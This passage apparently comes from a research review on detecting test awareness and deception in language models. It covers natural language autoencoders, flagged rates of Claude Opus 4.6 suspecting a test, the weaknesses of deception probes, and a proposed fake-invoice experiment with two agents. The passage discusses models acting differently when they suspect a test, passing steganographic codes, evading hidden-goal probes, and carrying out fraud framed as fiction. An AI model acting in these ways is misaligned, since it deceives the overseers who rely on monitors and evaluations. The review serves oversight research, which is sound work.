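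A natural language autoencoder translates activations into ordinary text. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One copy receives the activations from a single token and writes a short description. The other sees only the description and tries to reconstruct the activations. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction, and the researchers score the pair by

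1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of the activations from their mean).

If the error is 0.15 and the distance is 0.50, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.7. Always guessing the mean scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The finished systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

Under this formula, the description could be false, or even mean something other than what it appears to mean. The two copies could pass information in a private code, as steganographic agents do. To check for this, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so there was little sign of a code.

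The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture anything that affects the model's behaviour. A user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its instructions included a statement that even numbers would be rewarded. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers then took a description of its activations, changed "rewarded" to "penalised", reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activations. This made Opus 4.6 give odd numbers much more often, while a random change of the same kind had less effect.

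#### How often did Opus 4.6 suspect a test?

In one run of a blackmail scenario, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about being tested. But a description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To count such cases, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each transcript and had a judge model read the descriptions. They flagged a transcript if at least one description showed awareness of a test. The judge agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions. The table combines their results with figures from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the same work.

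| Material | Share flagged for test awareness |
|---|---|
| Real conversations on Claude.ai | under 1% |
| Anthropic's internal coding sessions | 4% |
| Tests of whether the model does damage while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of programming problems | 26% |

In the tests of damage while coding, Opus 4.6 never wrote that it suspected a test. The share flagged was above 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model's text never mentioned a test.

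The 5% threshold is too generous. The researchers treat the 4% from the coding sessions as the noise level, but that is only two of 50 transcripts, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 14%. The 16% and 26% results are more convincing. Recognising a famous set of programming problems is also very different from believing that nothing one does is real.

Flagging a transcript on the strength of one description in 50 can cause errors in both directions. Suppose one description in 1,000 wrongly mentions a test. If the errors are independent, the share of innocent transcripts flagged is

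1 − 0.999⁵⁰ ≈ 5%.

If a model's suspicion shows up in only 20 of a response's 4,000 tokens, a sample of 50 tokens has only about a 22% chance of including any of them. Sampling so few tokens probably helps explain why, on the blackmail test, the method found less awareness than Opus 4.6 expressed in writing. It can't be the only reason, because the suspicion was also missing from descriptions of tokens right next to where the model wrote it.

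#### Changing how real a scene seems

Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made changes that should strengthen or weaken it and checked whether their measure shifted accordingly.

One method is steering, which means adding a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes. The direction came from comparing the model's activations under a prompt that announced a test with those under a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the direction increased the measured awareness on all six evaluations tried, and subtracting it reduced it. This is weaker support than it seems, because steering alters the same activations that the autoencoder reads. The result shows that the autoencoder can detect an inserted signal, but that signal may not be the same as the one in a naturally suspicious model.

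Rewriting the prompts avoids this problem. In one case, a multiple-choice question about an unknown chemical became a chatty message from someone who had just made the compound in a lab and wanted help identifying it. The researchers had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations in this way. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

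These comparisons measure only suspicion, so they don't show how Opus 4.6 would have treated Kyle if it had been less suspicious, which is what an overseer would most like to know.

#### Known errors

The descriptions often contain false statements. One description of a rhyme involving a carrot and a rabbit quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes are more reliable than details, and that a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. But they could check only claims about the text, and a false claim about what the model suspects would be much harder to catch.

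The measure isn't calibrated either. A result of 20% doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing sets of transcripts.

The autoencoder also writes hundreds of tokens for every activation it translates, so Anthropic considers it impractical to use on every token of a long transcript. Anthropic also had an AI auditor investigate a model that researchers had given a hidden motive. Without access to the training data, the auditor identified the motive in only 12% to 15% of attempts with an autoencoder, compared with under 3% with other tools.

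By December 2026, Anthropic was using such translation tools as a basis for monitoring its deployed models, but Lindsey considers them not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

### Why a deception probe can mislead

A probe for deception could mistake a pretended conspiracy for a real one, even if it seems easier to use than other methods. For example, a firm might ask A and B to write a scene for a fraud-awareness course, in which two clerks agree to approve a fake invoice. The agents are doing honest work, but nearly every line they write is about deceiving someone.

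A probe may well flag them. Mohsin and Rahman review research on single models, including 2025 work by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose probes caught lies with few false alarms but also responded to honest text that merely discussed deception. Similarly, the two Claude Code sessions in which the autoencoder found test awareness were conversations about designing evaluations. In each case, the detector responded to the topic of the text rather than the situation of the model processing it.

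Probes can also respond to the prompt. Kumar reported in 2026 that deception probes react to a deceptive prompt whether or not the model then deceives anyone, much as collusion probes react to an instruction that an agent has refused. In other work that Mohsin and Rahman cite, Boxo and colleagues removed the words that stated the behaviour, and the probes' AUROC fell by 0.10 to 0.30.

A remedy would be to train the probe on deception that nobody asked for and on honest fiction about deception. Fiction is easy to produce, but Smith and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that labelled examples of unrequested deception are rare.

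A deception probe might also miss agents that commit real fraud while flagging agents that only write a fraud scene for training. Mohsin and Rahman mention Haralambiev's finding that a model trained to believe in its harmful goal can evade probes for hidden goals. An agent that mistakes a real fraud for a game might similarly show few signs of deception, because it doesn't treat its actions as deception.

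### An experiment with agents that talk to each other

The blackmail study and the work on autoencoders examine one model at a time. Colosseum and NARCBench examine groups, but they vary the agents' channels and instructions, not whether the agents take the scene to be real. The attack on Hugging Face can't provide this evidence either because, as far as the published reports show, nobody read the activations of the main model involved (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*). Henry also quotes Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which wrote in December 2025 that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as those of agents in complex environments.

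An experiment could use the invoice agents in a simulated company where no money can move. The experimenter records a conversation in which A proposes approving a fake invoice and B agrees, then restarts B many times from the end of that conversation. The messages are the same in every run, but B's instructions describe an ordinary month-end check in half of the runs and a scene for a fraud-awareness course in the other half. B then works through the folder with access to a payment tool.

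The tool needs some care. If a dummy tool returns the same confirmation as a working one, B can't tell them apart, and comparing them would show nothing about B's beliefs. So the experimenter should also vary what B learns about the tool. Under each framing, half of the runs state that payments go through and half that the tool is disconnected. Whether B approves the fake invoice when it thinks payments go through would then show how far the part extends:

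| When does B approve the fake invoice? | What this suggests |
|---|---|
| Under both framings | Taking the scene for fiction doesn't hold B back |
| Only when it is a scene for a course | B acts out its part, so calling a fraud a story could be enough to get one |
| Only when it is a real check | Tests that look artificial underestimate the danger |
| Under neither | B's agreement was only talk |

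Extra runs in which neutral text replaces A's proposal would show whether B needed the conversation at all, as in Zhu's experiments.

B may not believe its instructions, however, and a prompt that insists everything is real could look suspicious. The experimenter should therefore also vary how realistic the files and emails are, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with their prompts. An autoencoder could translate B's activations just before B approves or rejects the invoice, when its view of the situation matters most, instead of at 50 random points. The most informative comparison would be between runs with the same prompt in which B chose differently, as in Mohsin and Rahman's test of agents that were free to join or refuse.

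Pairs of agents also allow a test that isn't possible with a single model. The experimenter can tell A that the scene is fiction and B that it is real, then let them talk freely. A might propose the fraud as a line in a story, and B might actually carry it out. An observer who read only A's activations would correctly conclude that A was playing a part, but would miss the danger from B.

The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. A gap as large as that between 55.1% and 6.5% would show up in a few dozen runs. The experimenter would need about 290 runs under each framing to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 30% at the usual 5% significance level.
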